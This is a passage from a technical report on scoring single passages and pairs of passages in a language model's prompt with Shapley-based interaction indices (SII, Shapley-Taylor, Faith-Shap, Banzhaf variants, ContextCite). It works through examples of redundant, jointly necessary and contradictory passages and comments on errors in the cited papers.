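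Dhamdhere and colleagues show how large the discrepancy can become. In one example, three features each add 1 to v, and all three together add a further amount c. They would expect each pair to get c/3, as it does under their own Shapley-Taylor index. SII gives each pair c/2, so the three pair scores add up to 3c/2 instead of c. In a second example, v is 1 only when all n features are present. Each pair then gets 1/(n − 1), and the n(n − 1)/2 pairs together get n/2. If ten passages are all needed, the pair scores add up to 5, although v is only 1. Dividing every score by a constant would not fix this, because the right constant depends on the sizes of the groups that interact. They add that when any two of three features are enough, SII is zero for every pair.

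Whether the inflation is a defect depends on what the scores are for. SII is unsuitable for paying sources for their contributions, because that requires dividing a fixed total. But c/2 is the correct score for A and B under the recursive axiom, which compares A's value when B is always present with its value when B is never present. A shares the extra amount c equally with C when B is always present, and gets none of it when B is never present. The scores for A and C and for B and C measure the same three-way effect, so adding all three scores counts it more than once. Grabisch and Roubens did not design the index to divide a total. They considered interaction meaningful only for two or more players, and the Shapley value came from the natural extension of the formula to one player.

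Larger groups also make individual scores harder to compare. If m passages state the same fact and any one of them is enough for the answer, two of them have a pair effect of −1 only when no other copy is in the background. Their score is −1/(m − 1), which is −1 for two copies, −1/2 for three and −1/9 for ten. A search system that returns many copies of a fact therefore produces pair scores close to zero, even though all but one of those passages could be removed. Many small negative scores among the same passages are a reason to test the group as a whole.

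### Correcting the single scores: k-SII

Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, restore efficiency by adjusting the lower-order scores. They call the results n-Shapley values, while Muschalik and colleagues call them k-SII, where k is the size of the largest groups that receive a score. When k = 2, pairs keep their SII scores and each single passage gives up half the sum of its pair scores:

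k-SII(i) = φ(i) − ½ Σ SII(i, j),

where the sum runs over all other passages j. Each pair score enters the total once for the pair and is subtracted by half from each of its two members, so the total is again that of the Shapley values. For two jointly necessary passages the correction gives 0 to each passage and 1 to the pair. For two redundant passages it gives 1 to each passage and −1 to the pair. Both results are easy to read, because they equal the Möbius coefficients.

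The correction's effects are less intuitive with three passages. The table shows the scores for the prompt in which C alone is enough, as are A and B together.

| Group | SII up to pairs | k-SII, k = 2 | k-SII, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C | 2/3 | 7/6 | 1 |
| A, B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| A, C | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| B, C | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| A, B, C | no score | no score | −1 |
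| Total | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

At k = 2, C has a score of 7/6, more than the whole prompt achieves. A has a score of 1/6, although A alone does not help the model. At k = 3, a further correction changes the pair scores as well, and every score equals its Möbius coefficient. The negative score for A and C disappears because their overlap depends on B and is now counted in the score for the triple. Pair scores computed for different values of k are therefore not comparable.

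Bordt and von Luxburg prove that the scores recover the exact contribution of every group when v contains no interactions among more than k features. At k = 2, a passage's single score is then its effect when added to an empty prompt. If larger groups interact, the single score also includes a(T) × (1/|T| − 1/2) for every group T of three or more passages that contains the passage. The factor multiplying a(T) is −1/6 for a group of three and approaches −1/2 as groups get larger.

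The negative factor can mislead a user who reads the single scores as importance. If three passages are jointly necessary, each has a Shapley value of 1/3 and two pair scores of 1/2, so its corrected score is 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6. With ten jointly necessary passages, the corrected score is −0.4. The model needs every one of these passages to answer, yet a user who deletes passages with negative scores would delete them all.

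A different correction would not help as long as the pairs keep their SII scores. When t passages are jointly necessary, the pair scores sum to t/2, so efficiency requires the single scores to sum to 1 − t/2. Symmetry then gives each passage a score of 1/t − 1/2.

Dhamdhere and colleagues raise the same objection using their example with the extra amount c. They give the corrected single score as 1 − c/3, but their formula gives 1 + c/3 − c/2 = 1 − c/6. The score therefore becomes negative when c exceeds 6, not 3, which weakens their example but not the objection. An analyst who doesn't need the scores to add up can avoid the problem by reporting Shapley values for single passages and SII for pairs. The Shapley value is still a passage's average effect, and the pair scores don't change.

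### Equal weights: the Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index, which Fujimoto and colleagues credit to Roubens, averages the same pair effects but gives every background set the same weight, 1/2^(n − 2). For four passages, each of the four background sets has a weight of 1/4. The index satisfies the same four axioms as SII, with Banzhaf values instead of Shapley values as the scores for single passages. A passage's Banzhaf value is its average effect on v when all background sets count equally.

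Grabisch and Roubens showed that both indices average the pair effect over random sets of the other passages, where each passage is included independently with probability p. For the Banzhaf interaction index, p is always 1/2. For SII, p is drawn at random for each set, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The Banzhaf index therefore describes prompts from which about half the passages are missing, while SII gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly complete prompts. With a hundred passages, almost all the sets in the Banzhaf average contain between a third and two thirds of the other passages. A user who wants to cut one or two passages from the full prompt learns little from such sets.

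The equal weights also make pair scores shrink faster as groups get larger. For ten passages that state the same fact, the Banzhaf score of each pair is −1/256, compared with −1/9 for SII, because the two passages interact only when the other eight are absent. For ten jointly necessary passages, the scores are 1/256 and 1/9, because a pair interacts only when the other eight are all present. With a noisy value function, an analyst could not tell 1/256 from zero.

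In return, the Banzhaf index is consistent when passages are merged, a property that Grabisch and Roubens call generalized 2-efficiency. Suppose an answer requires four sentences, A, B, C and D, each a separate passage. The Banzhaf score of every pair is 1/4. If the analyst merges C and D into one passage, its score with A is 1/2, the sum of A's earlier scores with C and D. Under SII, those earlier scores are 1/3 each and sum to 2/3, but A's score with the merged passage is 1/2. With the Banzhaf index, scores for sentences therefore add up to scores for paragraphs, which is not generally true of SII.

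Banzhaf values lack efficiency even when only single passages receive scores. For example, three jointly necessary passages have a value of 1/4 each, which leaves a quarter of the total unassigned. *Approximations of Lovasz extensions and their induced interaction index* (2007) mentions another justification for the Banzhaf interaction index, which is that it also arises from finding the simpler function that best approximates v. Tsai and colleagues' Faith-Banzhaf index is based on the same approach.

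## The Shapley-Taylor index: single passages measured alone, pairs given the rest

SII lacks efficiency because single passages keep their full Shapley values. In the Shapley-Taylor index, a passage's own score is its effect when it is the only passage in the prompt, and the pairs share the remainder. Dhamdhere and colleagues designed the index this way to restore efficiency, but it makes every single-passage score depend on a nearly empty prompt.

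### Scores from a random order

For k = 2, the score of a single passage is

ST(i) = v({i}) − v(no passages).

The pair score ST(i, j) is the average of the pair effect against a background set T over all orders of the n passages. In each order, T contains the passages ahead of whichever of i and j comes first.

In the earlier prompt where the model can answer from C alone or from A and B together, the single scores are 0 for A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The pair effect of A and B is 0 in the third of orders where C precedes both and +1 in the rest, so their score is 2/3. The pair effect of A and C is −1 in the third of orders where B precedes both and 0 in the rest, so their score is −1/3. B and C also score −1/3, by symmetry. The six scores add up to 1, as efficiency requires.

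The total is correct in each order, not just on average. In the order A, B, C, the pair effects are +1 for A and B, 0 for A and C, and −1 for B and C, whose background contains A. In the order C, A, B, all three are 0. The pair effects sum to 0 in both orders, so adding the single scores gives a total of 1 each time.

The background set is exactly T when the members of T fill the first |T| places, i or j comes next and the rest follow in any order. This happens in 2 × |T|! × (n − |T| − 1)! of the n! orders, so

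ST(i, j) = (2/n) Σ [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ] / choose(n − 1, |T|),

where the sum runs over every T that contains neither i nor j, and choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. With four passages, the weights for A and B differ from those of SII as follows.

| Background set | Weight in SII | Weight in Shapley-Taylor |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/6 |
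| D | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| C and D | 1/3 | 1/6 |

SII treats the pair as a single unit in a random ordering of the passages, so on average half of the other passages come before it. The Shapley-Taylor index places i and j separately and uses only the passages before the earlier one as the background, which on average is a third of the others. With ten passages, it gives the empty background a weight of 1/5 and the background of all eight other passages a weight of 1/45, whereas SII gives each 1/9.

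For other values of k, we need the effect of a group S of any size against a background T. This is δ(S, T) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |W|) v(T ∪ W), where the sum runs over the subsets W of S. For a pair it is the pair effect. The scores are then

- δ(S, no passages) if S has fewer than k members;
- (k/n) Σ δ(S, T) / choose(n − 1, |T|) if S has exactly k members, where the sum runs over every T that shares no passage with S.

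The first expression is the Möbius coefficient of S. When k = 1, only the second expression applies, and it is the Shapley value. When k = 3, pairs, like single passages, are measured only against the empty prompt. In the three-passage example, the score of A and B rises from 2/3 at k = 2 to 1 at k = 3, the other two pairs go from −1/3 to 0, and the triple gets −1. As with k-SII, pair scores for different values of k are not comparable.

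### The interaction distribution axiom

The four axioms do not determine how to divide the credit between two jointly necessary passages and their pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues add a fifth, the interaction distribution axiom, which gives all the credit to the pair. It applies to pure interactions, in which v equals a constant c when every passage in a group R is present and 0 otherwise. The axiom requires that every proper subset of R with fewer than k members gets a score of zero. At k = 2, a single passage therefore gets no credit for value that appears only when a larger group is present.

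The condition has to be that S is a proper subset of R. The preprint of *Faith-Shap* by Tsai and colleagues misprints it as "S is not a subset of R", which would make the axiom nearly useless because the dummy axiom already gives zero to any group with a member outside R. An index that gives single passages their Shapley values and gives every pair a score of zero would also satisfy the misprinted version.

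With the original wording, the five axioms determine every score. Suppose v is 1 when all t passages in R are present and 0 otherwise, with t at least 2. The dummy axiom gives zero to every passage and pair that reaches outside R. The new axiom gives zero to each single passage inside R, so efficiency leaves a total of 1 for the pairs inside R. By symmetry, the t(t − 1)/2 pairs share it equally and each gets 2/(t(t − 1)). Linearity extends this to any v through the Möbius coefficients:

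ST(i, j) = Σ a(T) / choose(|T|, 2),

where the sum runs over every group T that contains both i and j.

The random order gives the same result. The pair effect of i and j is 1 only when every other member of R is in the background, so the credit in each order goes to the last two members of R to arrive. Under the Shapley value, the credit goes to the last one.

This also links the two sets of scores. In a pure interaction among t passages, each member belongs to t − 1 pairs, and half of its pair scores adds up to 1/t, which is its Shapley value. By linearity, for any v,

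φ(i) = ST(i) + ½ Σ ST(i, j),

where the sum runs over all other passages j. An analyst who has the Shapley-Taylor scores can therefore recover the Shapley values without another model call. In the three-passage example, A gets 0 + ½ (2/3 − 1/3) = 1/6, as before.

The axiom is a choice, since other divisions also satisfy efficiency. In the conference version of their paper, Dhamdhere and colleagues mention applying the Shapley value a second time, to the Shapley values themselves, which gives each single passage and each pair in R the same score. Two jointly necessary passages and their pair would then get 1/3 each. Dhamdhere and colleagues leave open which axiom would lead to that division.

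At k = 2, each pair's score combines the interaction between its two passages with shares of the interactions among larger groups. Raising k separates more of these interactions but makes the explanation longer. Ten passages have 55 scores at k = 2 and 175 at k = 3.

### A Taylor series that starts from the empty prompt

A Taylor series describes a function by its value and derivatives at one point. Since v is defined only on sets of passages, it has no derivatives until one extends it to a continuous function. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, defined such an extension. Each passage i gets a number xᵢ between 0 and 1, and

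f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(S) × [product of xᵢ for i in S] × [product of (1 − xᵢ) for i not in S],

where the sum runs over all sets S of passages. The function is linear in each xᵢ and equals v when every xᵢ is 0 or 1. If a prompt includes each passage i independently with probability xᵢ, then f is the expected value of v.

Now let every passage have the same probability p, and write g(p) for the result. As p goes from 0 to 1, g goes from v(no passages) to v(all passages). The Taylor expansion of g at p = 0, stopped after the first derivative, is

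v(all passages) − v(no passages) = g′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − p) g″(p) dp.

The first derivative g′(0) is the sum of the derivatives of f with respect to each xᵢ at the empty prompt. Since f is linear in each xᵢ, the derivative with respect to xᵢ is passage i's single score, v({i}) − v(no passages), which is the change in v when passage i is added to the empty prompt.

The integral is the remainder, the part of the change that the single scores miss. Differentiating f twice with respect to the same xᵢ gives zero, so g″(p) contains only terms for pairs, and each pair appears twice. The term for i and j is their expected pair effect when each other passage is in the background with probability p. Calling this E(i, j, p), the pair's part of the remainder is

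ST(i, j) = ∫₀¹ 2(1 − p) E(i, j, p) dp.

To see that this matches the random-order definition, let each passage arrive at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1. The arrival time p of the earlier of i and j has density 2(1 − p), and each other passage has arrived by then with probability p. SII uses a uniform density for p instead, and the Banzhaf interaction index fixes p at 1/2. The three indices therefore average the same pair effects but weight prompts differently according to how many other passages they contain.

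In the three-passage example, g(p) = p + p² − p³. Its derivative at 0 is 1, which is the single score of C. Its second derivative is 2 − 6p, which gives a remainder of 0. The pair scores of 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3 also add up to 0.

The pairs' scores add up to exactly the Taylor remainder, however large it is, whereas most uses of Taylor series treat the remainder as an error that one hopes is small. Dhamdhere and colleagues make two slips that don't affect their theorem. They call this the Lagrange remainder, although the formula is the integral form, and in the last step of their proof they write the first argument of a Beta function as w + 1, where the integral requires w − k + 1.

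*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* raises the question of whether the Taylor series behind the index could also define interactions for continuous inputs, using an integral of second derivatives. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists Integrated Hessians, by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, as the continuous counterpart. This method isn't needed for passages in a prompt, because each passage is either present or absent.

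### Duplicates, bridging passages and contradictions

Suppose m passages each state that the Orla pump comes from Tarnby. Each is enough on its own, so each passage's single score is 1. The single scores add up to m, but v rises by only 1, so the pair scores must add up to 1 − m. By symmetry, each pair gets −2/m. The table compares this with other prompts in which all the relevant passages play the same role.

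| Relevant passages | Single score | Pair score | Pair score under SII |
|---|---|---|---|
| two, either enough | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| ten, any one enough | 1 | −1/5 | −1/9 |
| two, both needed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ten, all needed | 0 | 1/45 | 1/9 |
| three, any two enough | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| three, all needed | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Giving every duplicate full credit helps someone who wants to find all the passages that could have produced the answer. It misleads someone who adds up the single scores or treats each as the loss from deleting that passage, because deleting one of ten duplicates changes nothing. The correction is spread over the scores of the 45 pairs.

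Single scores, by contrast, understate the importance of a bridging passage. In the Lindqvist example, the passage naming the maker and the passage giving the location each have a single score of zero, while the pair scores 1. A user who ranks passages by their single scores would place both level with irrelevant text. When ten passages are all needed, each pair scores only 1/45, which measurement noise could easily hide.

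The bridging passage gets a single score of zero only if adding it by itself doesn't change v. In the earlier invented example about the actor's salary, the response repeated the actor's name, so the passage naming the actor has a single score of 6.9. The salary passage has a single score of 13.8, and the pair has a score of −6. When the prompt has two passages, the pair has only one background set, so the index can't correct for a badly chosen v.

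The last two rows of the table show a more serious limitation. If any two of three passages are enough, a user can delete one and keep the answer, but if all three are needed, deleting any one loses it. The Shapley-Taylor scores are the same in both cases, but the SII scores differ. When all passages play the same role, the Shapley-Taylor scores at k = 2 depend only on v for the empty prompt, one passage and all passages.

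Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise SII for giving each pair a score of zero in the any-two-of-three case, and find its score of −2 for the triple unintuitive. But the Shapley-Taylor index also gives the triple −2 at k = 3, with 1 for each pair. The indices do differ at k = 2, where Shapley-Taylor is better for showing that interaction exists at all and SII is better for showing whether a third passage is needed.

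Single scores aren't enough for contradictions either. When B contradicts A and makes the model drop the answer, B's single score is still 0 if v is already 0 for the empty prompt. The damage appears only in the pair score, which is −1. B's Shapley value is −1/2.

### How much depends on the empty prompt

Each single-passage score subtracts all of v(no passages), whereas a Shapley value subtracts only 1/n of it. An odd response to the prompt without passages therefore affects a single-passage score n times as much as it affects a Shapley value.

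Suppose a prompt tells the model to answer only from ten supplied documents. With no documents, the model might refuse or point out that they are missing, which would make the original response very improbable. If this lowers the log-probability for the empty prompt from −8 to −20 and changes no other value, every single-passage score rises by 12, even for irrelevant passages. Every pair score falls by 2.4, because the empty background has a weight of 1/5. All the passages would look useful and redundant with each other purely because the model reacted to having no documents. The Shapley values would rise by 1.2 and the SII pair scores would fall by 1.3.

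An analyst can test for this by adding a passage that is certainly irrelevant. If that passage gets a large single score, going from no documents to one matters more than what the document contains. Measuring every subset with the irrelevant passage included would then give a more sensible starting point.

*Explaining Graph Neural Networks via Structure-aware Interaction Index* (Bui, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) addresses a related concern about models that take graphs as input. Removing nodes can leave disconnected graphs unlike any in the training data, and the model's output on those may bias the scores. The paper's Myerson-Taylor index keeps the Shapley-Taylor formula but replaces the value of a disconnected graph with the sum of the values of its connected parts. A single node counts as connected, so the single scores still come from one node shown alone, the kind of unusual input that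 matters most for those scores.

The Taylor series could also start from the full prompt instead of the empty one. Single passages would then get their leave-one-out scores, and pairs would get the rest. Two duplicates would get 0 each and their pair +1, while two jointly necessary passages would get 1 each and their pair −1. The totals would still be correct, but the pair scores would have the opposite signs from those in the expansion from the empty prompt. This version violates the interaction distribution axiom, but it would suit a user who only wants to know what can be cut from the prompt as it stands.

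Tsai and colleagues object that scores for groups smaller than k use only the empty context, and that the scores for groups of size k can't make up for this. They give an 11-player game in which all the scores are zero although most groups have a nonzero value. In the index's defence, a single score has an exact, simple meaning and is easy to obtain. An analyst can get all the single scores and the exact total of the pair scores from n + 2 model calls, one each for the empty prompt, the full prompt and every passage alone. A negative total shows that redundancy or conflict outweighs synergy in the prompt, but not which pairs are responsible.

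### The original experiments

Dhamdhere and colleagues tried the index on three models that predate today's prompted language models. The closest to this report's setting was QANet, a reading-comprehension model that answers a question by marking a span of a paragraph. They ran it on SQuAD, a public set of questions about paragraphs, and treated each word of the question and the paragraph as a player. Earlier work had checked whether the model ignored important question words, but not which paragraph words it matched them with. The pair scores showed these matches. In one example, "percentage" in the question interacted with "percent" in the paragraph, and in another the match was on "total touchdowns".

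The exact formula requires v for every subset of the words, which would have taken too much computation, so they first used Integrated Gradients to select a few influential words and then computed interactions only among those. Integrated Gradients scores single features using the model's derivatives along a path from a blank input to the real one.

The shortcut can miss interactions. If a word helps when combined with one word and hurts when combined with another, its single score may be close to zero. Many duplicates that share credit may also each fall below the threshold. Jointly necessary words are less likely to be missed, because Integrated Gradients, like the Shapley value, divides the credit for a pure interaction among its members. Selecting by Shapley-Taylor single scores would discard all of these words. The paper doesn't specify whether the unselected words stayed in the text.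 If they did, the "empty" input was most of the original text, and the single scores avoided the problem of the nearly empty prompt.

For a second task, they applied the index to a model that rates sentiment, using a hundred test sentences from film reviews. In a sentence ending "won't be disappointed", negation produced an interaction equal to 0.778 of the total change in the rating. The word "crisp" had an interaction of 0.48 with the opening "A", although "A" had almost no effect alone. They attribute this to "crisp" having more effect at the start of a review.

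The third model predicted house prices from 13 features. For most of the influential pairs, the interaction had the opposite sign to the features' single scores, so the features acted as substitutes. Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest this is because the features are correlated. Retrieved passages with duplicated content would be correlated too.

These experiments illustrate the index but do not test it. The paper selects interesting word pairs, has no independent record of which interactions the models used, and does not compare indices on the three tasks. Its contribution is mainly theoretical, as Dhamdhere and colleagues state. Researchers still use the version for pairs. *Beyond Global Alignment* (2026) applies it to pairs of text and motion tokens in a system that matches descriptions with recorded movements. Because averaging over all orders would take too long, it trains a small model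 to approximate the scores.

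## Faith-Shap: pair scores as the best-fitting second-order model

At k = 2, the Shapley-Taylor scores reproduce v exactly for prompts with no passages, one passage or all of them, but they can be far off for the prompts in between. Faith-Shap scores are chosen so that the sum of the scores for the passages and pairs present is as close as possible to v across all prompts. These scores form a surrogate, a simple model that predicts v(S) from which passages are present.

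### One weight per passage

The simplest surrogate has no pair terms. In ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the analyst draws random subsets of the passages, with every subset equally likely, and records the log-odds of the original response for each. A regression then finds the weights that best predict these values in

predicted v(S) = w₀ + Σ w(i),

where the sum runs over the passages i in S. The weight w(i) is the score of passage i. The regression is a lasso, which penalises large weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose it because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In the example about Antarctica, 32 ablations were enough for a context of 98 sentences. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) also uses a linear surrogate with one weight per source.

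No linear function can reproduce either of the two-passage prompts about the Orla pump. Its pair effect is always

(w₀ + w(A) + w(B)) − (w₀ + w(A)) − (w₀ + w(B)) + w₀ = 0,

while the true pair effect is −1 for the redundant passages and +1 for the jointly necessary ones. The table gives the least-squares fit without a penalty when all four subsets count equally.

| Passages present | v when either suffices | Linear fit | v when both are necessary | Linear fit |
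|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | −1/4 |
| A | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| B | 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| A and B | 1 | 5/4 | 1 | 3/4 |

A and B have a weight of 1/2 in both fits. Only the constant w₀ differs, and ContextCite does not return it. Each fit misses every value by 1/4 but still explains two thirds of the variance in v. Cohen-Wang and colleagues test their scores by the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random ablations. Either fit would get 0.82 if the test included each subset once, so a fairly high correlation does not rule out strong interaction. They found lower correlations when they scored single words instead of sentences, and suggest that words may depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

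*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) studied redundancy by adding partial copies and near-duplicates of retrieved passages to prompts. It reports that methods that score each part of the prompt by its own effect fail when the context is redundant.

### A term for each pair

The natural extension gives every pair a weight as well:

predicted v(S) = w₀ + Σ w(i) + Σ w(i, j),

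where the second sum runs over the pairs with both members in S. For two passages, this function has four coefficients for four values, so it fits exactly and the weights are the Möbius coefficients. For ten passages it has 56 coefficients for 1,024 values, and an exact fit is possible only if no group of three or more passages has a Möbius coefficient of its own. Otherwise the scores depend on which errors the analyst most wants to avoid.

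In Faith-Shap, Tsai and colleagues minimise

Σ μ(|S|) × [ v(S) − predicted v(S) ]²,

where the sum runs over all subsets except the empty and the full prompt, and

μ(s) = (n − 1) / [ choose(n, s) × s × (n − s) ].

The prediction must be exact for the two remaining prompts. The constant w₀ must equal v(no passages), and all the coefficients must sum to v(all passages), which gives efficiency. For larger k, the function has a term for every group of up to k passages, and the weights μ stay the same.

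These weights are largest for very short and very long prompts. With ten passages, a prompt containing one passage counts 70 times as much as a prompt containing five. The ten one-passage prompts carry 20 per cent of the total weight, the ten nine-passage prompts another 20 per cent, and the 252 five-passage prompts only 7 per cent.

With three passages, Faith-Shap always gives the same scores as k-SII. In the prompt where the model can answer from C alone or from A and B together, those scores are 1/6 for A and for B, 7/6 for C, 1/2 for the pair A and B, and −1/2 for the other two pairs. The next table compares the predictions from these scores with those from the Shapley-Taylor index.

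| Passages present | v | Faith-Shap prediction | Shapley-Taylor prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, or B | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 7/6 | 1 |
| any two | 1 | 5/6 | 2/3 |
| all three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The score of 7/6 for C makes more sense as a regression coefficient than as a share of credit, because allowing an error of 1/6 for C alone avoids an error of 1/3 for every pair.

### How the axioms fix the weights

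Tsai and colleagues consider every index that comes from a fit of this kind and work out which weights produce an index that satisfies the four axioms. The weights must be positive, and only those on the empty and full prompts may be infinite.

- Linearity holds for any weights, because least-squares coefficients are weighted sums of the values v(S).
- Symmetry holds exactly when the weight of a prompt depends only on how many passages it contains.
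- Efficiency holds exactly when the fit must match v for the empty and full prompts.
- The dummy axiom then determines the remaining weights, apart from a common factor.

A small example shows how an irrelevant passage can restrict the weights. Suppose A and B are jointly necessary, C is irrelevant, and the surrogate has no pair terms. If each one-passage prompt has weight μ₁ and each two-passage prompt has weight μ₂, then C's score is

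(μ₁ − μ₂) / [ 3 (μ₁ + μ₂) ].

This is zero only if the two weights are equal, as they are in Tsai and colleagues' formula when n = 3. If the two-passage prompts had double weight, C would get −1/9 even though it never affects the response.

The uniqueness depends on using the same weights for every k. With only three passages and k = 2, any positive μ₁ and μ₂ would satisfy the dummy axiom, because when one passage is irrelevant there is no three-way interaction and a function with pair terms fits exactly. The case k = 1 rules out the alternatives. In that case the weights give the ordinary Shapley value, a result that Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, credit to Charnes and colleagues. Tsai and colleagues proved that the same weights still satisfy the dummy axiom when the surrogate includes pairs or larger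 groups.

### The pair score as an average of pair effects

No regression is necessary if v is known for every subset. For k = 2, the Faith-Shap score of a pair is

FS(i, j) = 6 Σ [ (|T| + 1)! (n − |T| − 1)! / (n + 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i, j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T) ],

where the sum runs over every background set T that contains neither i nor j. The weights add up to 1. For A and B in a prompt of four passages, they compare with those of the other indices as follows.

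| Background set | SII | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/10 | 1/4 |
| C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| D | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/4 |
| C and D | 1/3 | 1/6 | 3/10 | 1/4 |

Each passage outside the pair is in the background with probability p, where p has density 6p(1 − p) in Faith-Shap, a uniform density in SII, and density 2(1 − p) in Shapley-Taylor. With ten passages, the empty background has a weight of 3/55 in Faith-Shap, about half its weight in SII and a quarter of its weight in Shapley-Taylor.

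The regression gives more weight to nearly empty and nearly full prompts, but the pair score gives more weight to medium-sized backgrounds. This is because the regression can estimate a pair's score only by comparing prompts that differ in which of the two passages they contain. Nearly empty prompts mostly lack both passages and nearly full ones mostly contain both, which offsets their larger weights.

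In terms of Möbius coefficients, the scores for k = 2 are

FS(i, j) = Σ 6 a(T) / [ |T| (|T| + 1) ] and

FS(i) = Σ 2 (2 − |T|) a(T) / [ |T| (|T| + 1) ],

where the sums run over the groups T that contain the pair or the passage. An interaction among three passages therefore adds half its coefficient to each of its pairs and subtracts a sixth from each single score.

Fumagalli and colleagues point out that no simple formula in terms of effects against background sets is known for the lower-order scores. For k = 2, however, there is an easy route:

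FS(i) = φ(i) − ½ Σ FS(i, j),

where φ(i) is the Shapley value and the sum runs over all other passages j. Every index that satisfies the four axioms at k = 2 obeys the same equation. Once the pair scores are fixed, so are the single scores, and k-SII, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap differ at k = 2 only in how they average the pair effects.

Faith-Shap distinguishes two prompts that Shapley-Taylor cannot. When any two of three passages are enough, each pair scores 0 and each passage 1/3. When all three are necessary, each pair scores 1/2 and each passage −1/6. Anyone who deletes passages with negative scores would therefore still remove necessary ones, although with many passages these scores are closer to zero than in k-SII. For ten jointly necessary passages, each single score is −0.15, compared with −0.4 in k-SII.

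### Equal weights: Faith-Banzhaf

Faith-Banzhaf uses the same function but gives all 2ⁿ subsets equal weight, including the empty and full prompts, and does not require an exact fit for any of them. Tsai and colleagues show that it is the only best-fit index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and generalized 2-efficiency, the merging property of the Banzhaf interaction index. At k = 2, its pair scores are the Banzhaf interaction scores. The single scores are

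FB(i) = a({i}) − Σ (|T| − 2) a(T) / 2^(|T| − 1),

where the sum runs over groups T of three or more passages that contain i.

The idea of scoring pairs by fitting the best second-order model is older than the name Faith-Shap. Marichal and Mathonet credit Hammer and Holzman with solving the problem for k = 1 and k = 2, and Grabisch and colleagues with solving the general case. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) estimates second-order Faith-Banzhaf scores for CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

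Adding pair terms to ContextCite's regression and dropping the penalty gives an estimate of the Faith-Banzhaf scores. Keeping each passage with probability 1/2 is the same as choosing uniformly among all subsets, so the average squared error over random ablations estimates the equal-weight average over all subsets. With enough ablations, the fitted coefficients approach the Faith-Banzhaf scores.

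If the analyst keeps passages at a different rate, the same regression estimates a different index. Marichal and Mathonet study the general case, in which each passage is present independently with its own probability, and credit its solution to Ding and colleagues. The pair coefficient is the expected pair effect when the other passages appear with those probabilities. Their example has three players, any two of whom are enough. If the third player is present with probability p, the pair score of the other two is 1 − 2p. This is 0 when p = 1/2 but −0.8 when p = 0.9, because the third passage is then nearly always present and either of the others completes the answer. An analyst who removes a tenth of the passages each time would therefore call the two redundant, while one who removes half would see no interaction.

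Equal weights have a serious weakness when a search system returns many copies of a fact. If ten passages each give the answer, only one of the 1,024 subsets, the empty one, lacks it. Faith-Banzhaf then gives each passage a score of 0.02 and predicts a v of 0.95 for the empty prompt, where the true value is 0. Faith-Shap has to match the empty prompt, so it gives each passage 0.35 and each pair −0.05. But even this best-fitting second-order function describes the prompt poorly. It predicts 0.35 for one copy and 1.27 for seven, when the true value is 1 for both.

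Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of weights for scores of single passages, using a lasso for both. Removing the highest-scoring passages lowered the log-probability of the response more when the regression used equal weights, especially when it was fitted to few ablations. This suggests that noise in the estimates explains at least part of the advantage of equal weights, so the comparison is weak evidence about which exact scores are better.

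### What a sparsity penalty changes

A lasso can fit a surrogate that has more coefficients than there are ablations. *Tokengeist* (2026), which traces the sources of responses in long conversations, ran ContextCite with 64 ablations on conversations with a median of 77 sentences. The measurements alone don't determine 77 weights, and the lasso returned only a few nonzero ones. A surrogate with pair terms would need 3,004 coefficients for 77 sentences, so the result would depend far more on the penalty.

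A fixed penalty also pulls the scores away from Faith-Banzhaf, even with unlimited ablations. It makes the scores nonlinear in v, so the scores for two sentences of a response need not add up to the scores for both sentences together.

The penalty can also hide redundancy more easily than joint necessity. Suppose an analyst fits the two-passage prompts by minimising the mean squared error plus 1/16 of the sum of the absolute weights, excluding the constant. The jointly necessary pair's score falls from 1 to 5/6, but the redundant pair's score goes from −1 to 0. The penalty favours joint necessity because describing it takes one nonzero weight, compared with three for redundancy.

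This asymmetry comes from coding a present passage as 1 and an absent one as 0. If the analyst codes them as +1 and −1 instead, the two single weights and the pair weight all have a size of 1/4 in both prompts, so the penalty is the same for both. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) uses this second type of coding for its sparse surrogates. An analyst who uses the first coding should refit without the penalty, on the passages that matter, before concluding that two passages do not overlap.

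### Two games with eleven players

Tsai and colleagues use two invented games to argue that Faith-Shap gives more sensible scores than the older indices. In the first, eleven people are available to work on a task. One person alone achieves nothing, and a group of s people, with s at least 2, achieves s − p × s(s − 1)/2. Each person adds 1, but each pair subtracts p because its members may not cooperate, so returns diminish. The comparison below uses p = 0.1.

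In the second game, each member of a family can manage one wind turbine. The family already owns one turbine, so v is 3 for a single member. The builder gives a discount on larger orders, so for s ≥ 2 members, v is 2s − 2 ln(s + 1). The preprint has a plus sign before the logarithm, but the reported scores fit a minus sign. The second member lowers v by about 1.2, but from the third member on, each new member adds more than the one before.

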